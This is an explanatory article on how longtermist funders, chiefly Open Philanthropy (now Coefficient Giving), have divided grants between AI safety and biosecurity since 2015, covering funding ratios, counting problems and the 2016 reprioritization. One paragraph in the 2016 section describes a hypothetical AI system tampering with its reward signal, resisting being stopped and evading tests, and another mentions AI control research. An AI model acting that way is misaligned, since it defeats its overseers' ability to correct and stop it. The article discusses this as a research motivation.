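# How longtermist philanthropy has divided its money between AI safety and biosecurity since 2015

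## The funders and the two fields they pay for

Longtermist philanthropy is giving that puts great weight on future generations, and therefore on preventing catastrophes that could end or cripple civilization. Two of its main causes are AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing such a catastrophe, and biosecurity, the effort to prevent or withstand the worst pandemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Since 2015 a handful of funders have paid for most of the philanthropic work on both. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest.

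These funders now give several times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. The amounts each field received and the funders' reasons are partly documented. It is harder to establish whether the growth in AI safety funding reduced funding for biosecurity, because that depends on what the funders would have done with the money otherwise.

### What the grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund supports technical research on making AI systems controllable and trustworthy, work on governance and policy, and training for people who want to enter the field. It also backs projects that would matter most if AI able to transform society arrives within a few years.

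Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is a typical grantee at the research end. It pioneered "AI control", the design of safety measures that still work when the AI model is trying to defeat them. Epoch AI instead gathers and publishes data on AI progress, such as how much computing power goes into leading models. Companies have little commercial reason to compile such data for the public. Both grantees have grown fast on Coefficient's money. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of both programs reported more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch. Coefficient's staff have been urging grantees like these to budget for more computing power and higher salaries.

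Biosecurity money buys more physical things. Its main target is what the field calls a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), an event severe enough to threaten civilization as a whole. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for biosecurity, the team asked for four kinds of project:

- ways to stop transmission, such as stockpiled respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapors
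- safeguards on dangerous technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA
- policy and advocacy
- recruitment and training

The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity works on the first of these, developing protective equipment, glycol vapors that disinfect air, and far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light meant to disinfect rooms while people are in them. SecureBio works on detection and policy. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records a grant of $4 million over three years. The funder separately gave $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material from sources such as wastewater to catch new pathogens early. These sums differ from Redwood's partly because of timing, since Coefficient's grants in both fields were much smaller before 2026.

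Priorities within biosecurity have also changed. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* fund gives sequencing and far-UVC as examples of its grantees' work, but in the 2026 call the team placed both outside its core priorities and warned applicants that such proposals were much less likely to succeed. Respirators, clean air and safeguards against AI-assisted weapons had become higher priorities.

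### Whose money, and who decides

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Besides work on catastrophic risks, it funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, housing reform and other causes. For most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 to loosen that association. Each program became a fund that other donors could join, and the leadership hoped a new name would show those donors they were welcome. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the year's giving across all causes at over $1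 billion. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $200 million of that, so roughly four-fifths still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

Coefficient's program staff find and investigate the grants. Since a recent reform, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Good Ventures sometimes declines to fund a project that Coefficient's staff recommend, and the staff then look for another donor. The same person leads grantmaking in both AI and biosecurity, but the AI teams are much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a public grantmaking platform, counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. The biosecurity fund lists eleven people in total.

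The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement for cost-effective giving. It pooled donations, and its grants were chosen by part-time managers, most of whom worked mainly on the kind of project the fund supported. The grants were small and were often the first outside funding a person or organization received. EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, counts more than 820 of them, totaling just under $35 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, supported EA Funds financially and at one point employed the LTFF's chair. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy later set out to reduce this overlap.

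The LTFF is also a small example of AI displacing biosecurity within a fund's remit. In 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Long-Term Future Fund*, still described a special focus on both AI and catastrophic biological risks. By August 2026, when its managers wrote *Closing the LTFF*, the fund had dealt mostly with AI for some years. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will for now support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds says this is because it sees fewer opportunities elsewhere in biosecurity and has little in-house expertise.

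Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. It designs their giving strategies and recommends grants, but the donors usually make the final decision. Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025 across all its causes. It also runs pooled funds, where its own staff choose the grants. Longview reported that one of these, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 for work on catastrophic risks from new technology. Longview is now closing that fund, and its remaining public fund pages cover AI and nuclear weapons policy.

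The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was founded in 2019 and distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Unlike Open Philanthropy, it has no permanent program officers. Temporary evaluators, twelve of them in 2026, assess applications through the S-Process. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and the funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost. Most of the grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. In 2026, SFF's main round had more than one funder for the first time, as Moskovitz joined Tallinn. According to Manifund, Moskovitz contributed $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million. Nearly half the round therefore came from one of the two people behind Good Ventures, though the set of evaluators was different from the one Good Ventures uses.

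The FTX Future Fund lasted from February to November 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead led a team of four. At its launch, the fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). A team that size could hardly give away so much while investigating each grant at length, so it tested decentralized methods. These included an open call, which drew about 1,700 applications, and regranting, in which outside individuals receive a budget and the funder largely accepts their choices. The fund's areas of interest included AI and biosecurity. When a reader asked whether the list was in order of importance, the team said it was not, and that they disagreed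 about what the order should be.

The newest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so its wealth rises and falls with an AI developer's. In March 2026 the foundation announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion across several programs over the following year, partly as a start on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience program, which covers both the safety of AI models and protection against biological threats. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. As of November 1, 2026 it had not published a list of them, so outsiders cannot tell how it divides the money between the two fields.

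Open Philanthropy started funding both fields in 2015, when it ranked biosecurity first, and moved AI to the top in 2016. The Future Fund launched and collapsed in 2022. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, new sources of AI safety money appeared, including Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund built to move quickly. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2026, Coefficient sharply expanded its giving to both fields, the LTFF closed, and the OpenAI Foundation began building its resilience program.

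### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Coefficient has kept these criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025) defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness concerns how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, because another dollar should do more good where there is less. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can add to progress. The funder uses all three as proxies for how much good another dollar would do.

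Coefficient's work on lead poisoning is the clearest example of the test. Lead contributes to around a million deaths a year, comparable to tuberculosis or malaria. Before Coefficient and its partners set up a dedicated fund, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what went to either disease. An extra $1 million would have raised spending on lead by 7–10%, but spending on malaria by about 0.1% at most. If equal percentage increases produce roughly equal progress, the extra money would do far more against lead. Whether they do depends on tractability, and there was evidence that lead poisoning is tractable. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%.

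The results of grants for AI safety or preventing engineered pandemics can't be measured this precisely, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented. Coefficient concedes that when the goal is, say, a lower chance of catastrophic bioterrorism, formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is "less illuminating", and that its staff rely more on qualitative comparison and on ranking the options. The test lists the factors to consider when choosing between AI and biosecurity, but funders have to judge how much weight to give each one, and two careful people can disagree, as the Future Fund's staff evidently did.

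Neglectedness is also an awkward criterion when one funder supplies much of a field's money. The more Coefficient gives to AI safety, the less neglected the field becomes, which weakens the case for the next grant. In principle, a field's high ranking should fall as its funding grows, unless the problem grows or good projects multiply fast enough to keep pace.

### Why one funder's ranking matters so much

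When a field has many funders and one changes its mind, others may fill the gap. AI safety has had less of that protection. Six weeks before the renaming, Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures made up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

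A funder's ranking of causes affects grantees through staffing as well as budgets. Muehlhauser (2026), a leader of Coefficient's AI work, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when his team makes one fewer hire, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF doubted this, saying that he could name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million each and that SFF's temporary recommenders manage to fund such groups within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization may be short of money because it is waiting to be investigated, because it is holding out for another donor to avoid depending on Coefficient alone, or because its next project falls below the minimum expected good per dollar that Coefficient requires. The exchange did not settle whether SFF's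 quicker method picks worse grants, but by Muehlhauser's account, a staff shortage at a field's main funder can delay grants by a year.

More donors would not necessarily mean more independent judgments about what to fund. Coefficient advises over 20 individuals who give substantially to AI safety, and where they follow its recommendations, their gifts add money but largely reflect Coefficient's judgment. Longview and SFF matter as separate sources of judgment, even when their totals are small.

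Biosecurity looks even more exposed. Governments spend on pandemic preparedness, but among the funders described here only Coefficient has a long-standing team devoted to catastrophic biological risk. SFF gives mostly to AI, the LTFF's successor requires an AI connection, and the OpenAI Foundation named a head of bio-resilience only in July 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants in both fields, gets much of its own funding from Coefficient. A group that makes respirators and has nothing to do with AI can apply to few of these funders, and its chances with most of those depend on how highly Coefficient ranks biosecurity that year.

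## What counts as an AI dollar or a biosecurity dollar

Coefficient Giving put its 2025 biosecurity grantmaking at $65 million. It gave 2.4 to 6.3 times as much to AI safety that year, depending on which of four defensible definitions of an AI safety grant is used.

| AI grants counted | AI total, 2025 | Ratio to biosecurity | AI policy included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone | $157M | 2.4:1 | No |
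| Public list of the Navigating Transformative AI fund | $324.3M | 5.0:1 | Yes |
| Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351M | 5.4:1 | Unclear |
| Public list plus the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund | $409.3M | 6.3:1 | Yes |

The technical AI safety figure comes from Berger, who reported that giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Early in 2025, the staff had concluded that the field was now short of money and people rather than promising ideas. They put out a call for proposals and changed the approval process so the team could move faster. Berger and Oehlsen give the size of the call as $40 million in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. The resulting 2.4:1 comparison is lopsided because it leaves AI governance and policy out of the AI side, while the $65 million for biosecurity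 presumably includes policy and training grants.

Coefficient also publishes a list of grants for each of its funds. Manifund added up the 2025 entries for the AI fund and got $324.3 million across 189 grants. That total includes policy work. Open Philanthropy's database also files policy grants under AI, including $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.0 million for GovAI, a research center on AI governance.

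The $351 million is Coefficient's figure for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where fieldbuilding means training, mentoring and events that bring people into the work. If that includes the $157 million for technical research, the other $194 million went to security and fieldbuilding. The label does not mention policy, but the total may include it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser, who directs the governance work, expected roughly $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. Coefficient later reported a figure of "over $1 billion" for the same year under the narrower label. If policy were a large extra item, the two figures would probably differ more, though this is a guess from two round numbers.

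In its headline figure of $409 million, Manifund counts all $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities fund as AI safety, which probably overstates how much of that money went to AI safety.

### Grants that fit both headings or neither

Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, such as academic research, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy noted that the team doing much of this work was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)".

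Some of this general money clearly goes to AI. Open Philanthropy's database lists an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research under the general heading, not the AI one. Some of it is meant for biosecurity. Abbey, a member of the capacity-building team, wrote *A Call for Biosecurity Fieldbuilding* to attract biosecurity projects, and judged the field likely to be neglected relative to AI safety on the margin. Other grants can't be divided between the two fields. Open Philanthropy gave $189,000 to Carreras con Impacto for a mentorship program and Spanish-language courses on global catastrophic risks, and students on these courses might end up in either field or neither.

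Counting all of the fund's $85 million as AI money produces the 6.3:1 ratio in the table. If a sixth of it went to biosecurity and the rest to AI, the ratio would be 5.0:1, the same as without the fund. An even split would lower it to 3.4:1. Because including the fund could raise or lower the ratio, it is safer to leave it out without a breakdown.

Grants for work on how AI changes biological risk could go under either heading. Open Philanthropy filed two SecureBio grants under AI. One, for $18,548, funded the AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard, a website tracking how leading models perform on biology tests. The other, a $37,000 grant described in *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, funded a study of how a group of experts scored on SecureBio's virology test, so that people could compare AI models with a team rather than a single virologist. But Open Philanthropy filed its $4 million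 in general support for SecureBio under biosecurity.

A grant for testing or restraining an AI model seems to count as AI even when the danger is a pathogen. This fits the funder's stated aims. Berger and Oehlsen give the design of bioweapons as an example of the extreme misuse of AI they want to prevent. Coefficient Giving lists its support for LAB-Bench, a benchmark that testers use to check new models for biological risks, among its successes in AI safety. But the boundary is not firm, since the 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, as summarized in *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, also invites work on reducing risks from AI.

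How the two SecureBio grants are classified hardly affects the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding. Lowering it from 5.0:1 to 4:1 would require moving about $13 million from AI to biosecurity, more than 200 times the two grants' combined value. Larger AI-bio grants could add up to that amount, but it would take quite a few.

Global Shield, a bigger case, advocates policies against global catastrophic risks in general, but Open Philanthropy filed the group's $2.32 million under AI. It also filed $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy under AI, for a grant with the same title, "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Some of this advocacy may well concern pandemics, but moving all of Global Shield's money to biosecurity would only lower the AI-to-biosecurity ratio from 5.0:1 to 4.8:1.

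Counting some science grants as biosecurity could lower the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding. Jacco Rubens, who tallied grants by funders associated with effective altruism, counted three of Open Philanthropy's categories as longtermist: AI, biosecurity, and science that supports biosecurity. Coefficient has not said whether its $65 million includes that third category. If it does not, adding about $16 million of such grants would lower the ratio from 5.0:1 to 4:1.

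A grant that involves AI or infectious disease doesn't necessarily belong in either column. Berger and Oehlsen mention the funder's support for David Baker, who uses AI to develop vaccines against hepatitis C and syphilis. They present this as a way to realize the benefits of AI. The work isn't AI safety, and neither disease is the kind of pandemic threat that longtermist biosecurity mainly addresses.

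### Approved, paid and published

The word "gave" can refer to at least three events. A funder approves a grant, someone pays it, and it may appear on a public list. Coefficient Giving says its staff first approve a grant conditionally. Its grants team then collects details from the grantee and checks legal restrictions before Coefficient formally recommends the grant to an outside funding partner. Payment can therefore come well after the decision, sometimes in a different year.

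Funders can approve far more money than they have paid out. According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across its programs but had paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's $1 billion goal for the year counts approvals. Comparing one funder's approvals with another's payments could make the first look several times more generous than it is.

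Multi-year grants distort annual totals in a similar way. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million. The full amount counts toward 2025 if grants are recorded at approval, but only about $8.5 million does if they are spread evenly over their term. The grant is also hard to classify because BlueDot works on both AI safety and biosecurity.

Counting a multi-year grant entirely in the year it is awarded distorts the biosecurity totals more than the AI totals, because the biosecurity totals are smaller. Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio a three-year, $4 million grant in November 2024. That grant equals 13% of the $30 million Coefficient reported for biosecurity that year, and it adds nothing to the 2025 figure, although SecureBio could still spend the money in 2025. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding in a single year therefore depends partly on which grantees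 were due for renewal. Timing also affects the AI totals. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Counting grants instead of dollars would be worse. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, was $160 million. Grant counts help show how many people or groups a funder reaches, but they are of very little use for measuring how it divides its money.

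The totals also depend on whose money is counted. Muehlhauser's $1 billion figure for 2026 excludes AI giving by the other donors Coefficient advises, and Moskovitz's contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is also separate. A comparison of AI safety and biosecurity funding should use money from the same source. If two funds report the same gift, adding their totals would count it twice.

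### What the public lists miss

Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months of awarding them. It sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first, and some entries combine several similar grants. In rare cases it leaves a grant off the list because publishing it could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective.

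Those delays are serious for recent years. In the autumn of 2026, Manifund found three large AI grants missing from the public list: the $160 million for Resolution, the more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Together they come to at least $240 million, while the 75 AI grants on the list for 2026 came to $240.6 million. The list therefore left out about half of the money already known from Coefficient's own announcements, and perhaps much more.

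The 2025 list has had more time to fill up, but it still looks incomplete. Berger counted more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, while the public list has 189 for the entire AI fund, including policy. Combined entries may explain some of that gap. The Global Shield entry, for example, covers two grants over two years, according to a note on Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* page. But combining entries wouldn't change the dollar total, and Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is $27 million higher than the list's, even though the label on that figure may not include policy. Fieldbuilding grants that Coefficient files under the GCR Opportunities fund could account for part of the difference.

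The grants that are never published are probably not a random sample. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, an earlier version of the policy, gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare. By that reasoning, a grant for AI lobbying is more likely to be left off the list than a grant to a university laboratory, so the lists may understate policy work more than research. Some biosecurity grants may also be sensitive, so it is hard to say whether the omissions make the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding look too high or too low.

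Published totals can later fall. Over two weeks in September 2026, the GCR Opportunities fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to about $85 million. Manifund took this as a sign that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies grants. The change would move the broadest ratio from 6.5:1 to 6.3:1 if the AI fund's total stayed the same.

Because of gaps like these, a fall in the most recent year of a public grants list may just mean that the funder hasn't finished publishing. Rubens at first concluded that grantmaking associated with effective altruism had declined steadily since 2022. Then a commenter pointed to evidence that the database might lack as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens adjusted for unpublished grants, added other funders, and withdrew the conclusion, warning that the corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 were not comparable with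 earlier years.

Third-party databases inherit these problems and can add their own. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a site that gathers the published grants of several funders. One early user found no Coefficient grants after September, although one of Coefficient's own fund pages listed newer ones. Another user noticed that the smallest "grants" looked like parsing errors. Foerster fixed both problems within days. Such a site makes grants easier to find, but it can't include grants that funders never published.

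Coefficient's grant categories have also become harder to check. Until mid-2025 it published a short summary of most grants, which is how outsiders can tell what SecureBio's $37,000 was for, but it no longer does this for new grants.

### The measure from here on

For 2024 onward, "the split" will mean Coefficient's own total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding compared with its own total for biosecurity. In 2025 the ratio was 5.4:1, with 84% of the combined money going to AI. Both totals come from one statement by the person who leads both programs, and neither depends on which grants have been posted online. Ratios based on public lists are weaker for this period because they compare an incomplete list of AI grants with Coefficient's own figure for biosecurity. If the $351 million total for AI does leave out policy, the true ratio is higher than 5.4:1.

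The choice of what to count affects the trend as well as the level. By Coefficient's totals, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding fell from 5.6:1 in 2024 to 5.4:1 in 2025. If only technical safety counts as AI funding, the ratio rose from 1.5:1 to 2.4:1.

For funders that have given no such totals, the ratios come from published grants and are rougher. Grants that could fit either category stay where the funder put them, so SecureBio's dashboard counts as AI. Funders also define their categories differently. The FTX Future Fund's closest category to biosecurity was "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe", which is broader than Coefficient's biosecurity category.

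## Why Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first in 2015 and AI first in 2016

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity as its top priority among catastrophic risks, with AI one of several causes below it. By the spring of 2016 it had put AI first, because its staff had become more confident that they could do useful work on AI and had decided to spend their senior people's time there. They hadn't found anything wrong with biosecurity, which still received more money than AI that year.

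### The disagreement in 2014

Berger gave an early ranking in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* in 2014, when Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell. He wrote that if he had to choose that day, he would pick biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) second, and AI third.

All three risks come at least partly from human activity, and Berger argued that such risks deserve more concern than asteroids or volcanoes. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If nature had a 10% chance of wiping them out every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably low. Humans have no such record of surviving engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Berger noted that the argument is weakened because only a species that survived could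 make the calculation.

Biosecurity appealed to Berger because it combined a credible current threat, mainly pandemic flu, with a more speculative one from future biotechnology. The U.S. government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. (Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, an early investigation of the field, gives nearly $6 billion for the same year.) But he knew of only one American foundation working on it, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which did so at a fairly low level.

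He was much less sure about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid arrival of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. He thought a funder might usefully pay credible researchers to assess the risk publicly, even if they concluded it was small. He guessed that any AI program would be smaller than the other two.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was already leaning toward AI before the events of 2015. In a note added to Berger's post, he said he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He agreed that expert opinion pointed the other way, but he thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a low chance of making a difference. He also suspected that researchers had no good reason for neglecting the problem, and he hoped to make AI a priority if that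 proved true.

### Why biosecurity came first in March 2015

By early 2015 Open Philanthropy wanted to spend less time choosing causes and more time making grants. Its goal for the next six months was to be close to at least one "big bet", meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. This goal influenced its ranking of causes by favoring those in which a specialist would have plenty to do.

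Biosecurity suited a specialist better than any other cause near the top of the list. Governments spent a great deal on it but left many gaps, and philanthropists spent little, so a modest private grant might improve the use of much larger public sums. The field was also complicated enough that a funder would need an expert to choose whether to work through local, national or international bodies, and through nonprofits or companies.

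Some biosecurity projects could also bring benefits soon, since better preparedness could help against the next natural pandemic as well as against the misuse of synthetic biology decades later. Open Philanthropy thought visible early results might make the long-term work easier to sustain, but also saw a risk that grantees would lose sight of the long-term purpose. Although the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had just drawn attention to the field, staff would have been surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising opportunities.

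The staff considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". They ranked AI lower because they had doubts about what they could fund, not because they thought it was less dangerous.

One doubt was that the field had few researchers or organizations to support. The other was how much would be left for others to fund after Elon Musk's recent commitment of $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. Apart from climate change and nuclear security, Berger had known of no catastrophic risk that attracted even that much a year from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy planned to stay in close touch with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit distributing Musk's money.

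### The Future of Life Institute grant

In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation of AI when it learned of the event, and it sent two representatives. An open letter afterward persuaded the staff that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and wanted research on them. This weakened Berger's reason for deferring to the skeptics. But the March ranking already took the conference into account, so the conference can't explain the later reversal by itself.

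The call for proposals that followed is a better explanation. FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's money, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Howie Lempel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the first round with Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, and they concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising projects. Musk's terms made the shortage worse. FLI had to pay out $2 million in each of three years, so it couldn't spend the full amount if it chose any shorter projects. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After attending the review panel's meeting in June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in the strongest group. Together, the two donors supported 37 projects.

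In March, AI had been held back by the question of whether Musk's gift would use up the good opportunities, and this was direct evidence that it had not. But Open Philanthropy had found room for only about 20% more than Musk was offering, which was far from showing that the field could absorb tens of millions. It had also found noticeably fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had led it to expect, and it thought other funders would probably have supported some of the winners anyway.

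By September, GiveWell was reporting that the project had made AI a higher priority. The staff felt they could have reached the same decision on the FLI grant in less time and made more progress on hiring a biosecurity specialist. So AI was already taking staff time from biosecurity while biosecurity officially ranked first.

The grant also helped Open Philanthropy find someone to run an AI program. Daniel Dewey had been closely involved in running FLI's call for proposals. In September GiveWell wrote that interest in the field was growing so fast that it might need a full-time specialist after all, and that a contractor was already investigating it. Dewey worked with Open Philanthropy on a trial basis and then joined full-time.

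### Staff time for AI, grant money for biosecurity

In April, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI would be a major priority because he judged it unusually strong on importance, neglectedness and tractability. He set no target for AI grants and warned that there might not be many. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million for biosecurity, the same target as for criminal justice reform and for farm animal welfare.

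The following month, Karnofsky made the full case for AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He described it as the organization's largest bet that year, mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. His argument followed the organization's three criteria.

On importance, Karnofsky was concerned with "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines roughly as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a capable system might pursue a goal that its designers had specified badly. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall, but that the stakes were high enough for a small probability to matter.

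The field also looked neglected. Universities and companies were doing a great deal of AI research, but little of it dealt with these risks. Musk was by then focusing his time and significant funding on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his main reservation. He had taken seriously the argument that transformative AI would rely on methods so different from current ones that early safety research would be useless. He now gave that argument less weight, partly because he thought the technology might arrive sooner and partly because he had learned of specific problems researchers could already work on.

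One such problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward signal. A system that plays a video game can raise its reward only by scoring more points, but a more capable system that operates in the real world might discover how to tamper with the signal, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it. Tests might not reveal this, because the system would need enough skill and access to find the strategy. Researchers could start looking for designs without this flaw long before anyone built a system able to exploit it.

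Karnofsky admitted that AI safety offered few grants he could make quickly. He normally preferred causes with many such grants, because Open Philanthropy was shorter on staff than on money. The shortage of grants had counted against AI in 2015, but in 2016 it became a reason to assign senior people to the cause, because somebody had to help build the field before it could use much money.

Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, later reported how the year had gone.

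| | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dewey full-time; significant time from Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead | One program officer, Jaime Yassif, from mid-2016 |
| Grant target for 2016 | None | At least $10M |
| Grants recommended | About $11M | A bit over $21M |
| Largest grant | $5.56M to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley | $16M to the Center for Health Security |

In its first year as the top priority, AI therefore received about half as much as biosecurity, or roughly a third of the combined total. These figures cover recommended grants, some of which Good Ventures would pay later. One think tank's grant made up three-quarters of the biosecurity money, and without it AI would have received about twice as much as biosecurity. Still, most of the biosecurity grants came after Yassif arrived, which supports the 2015 argument that a specialist could find plenty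 to fund. According to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography in U.S. Congress hearing records, she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky had expected the AI work to displace a lot of other work. He later said that it had not required cutting or suspending any other top-priority work. He and his colleagues spent less time than planned on cross-cutting tasks, such as comparing how much good different grants do, though separating from GiveWell had also taken up much of the year.

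### How much of the reversal rested on evidence

The evidence about neglectedness had changed most. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy did not know whether Musk had left anything for it to fund. A year later, it had read the applications and found more good proposals than the budget could cover, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's view of tractability changed partly because of new evidence. The applications showed that established academics would do this kind of research if someone paid for it, and researchers could now name problems to work on. Karnofsky also requested conversations with 35 AI researchers he didn't already know well, including likely critics, and had held 25 by May. He met fewer strong skeptics than he expected and became slightly more confident. But several prominent researchers who he thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk, and most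 of those who agreed had not thought much about the risks. The conversations took place in the couple of months before his May post and were partly about plans he had already formed, so they seem to have been more a check on the decision than a cause of it.

Open Philanthropy had little new evidence about how important each cause was. Its staff had already thought in March 2015 that AI might be the greater danger, and Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive was a judgment he called highly debatable. He argued that the stakes were far higher in AI than in any of the U.S. policy causes Open Philanthropy had taken on. He also wrote that he could think of no other development as likely to be as transformative over the same period, a claim that implicitly covers biotechnology. But he did not directly compare AI with pandemics or estimate what another dollar would achieve in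 each field.

Attention and staffing explain much of the rest of the change. AI had a conference and a call for proposals with deadlines, and a potential program officer emerged from the call. Open Philanthropy spent the same year waiting for a biosecurity specialist. By then Berger, who had ranked AI third, was leading the work on U.S. policy, and Karnofsky, who had always rated AI higher, was writing the plans. Karnofsky's *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) explains that Open Philanthropy deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers. A different leader might well have kept biosecurity first on the same facts.

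Karnofsky also worried that he and his closest advisers might be in an "echo chamber", and he had some reason to. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, GiveWell's staff had been talking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, since 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers were interested in it. They had also spoken with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the institute. Dewey had been a research associate at the institute and had worked at FLI. These contacts gave Open Philanthropy an early understanding of the arguments, but disproportionately from people who already accepted them.

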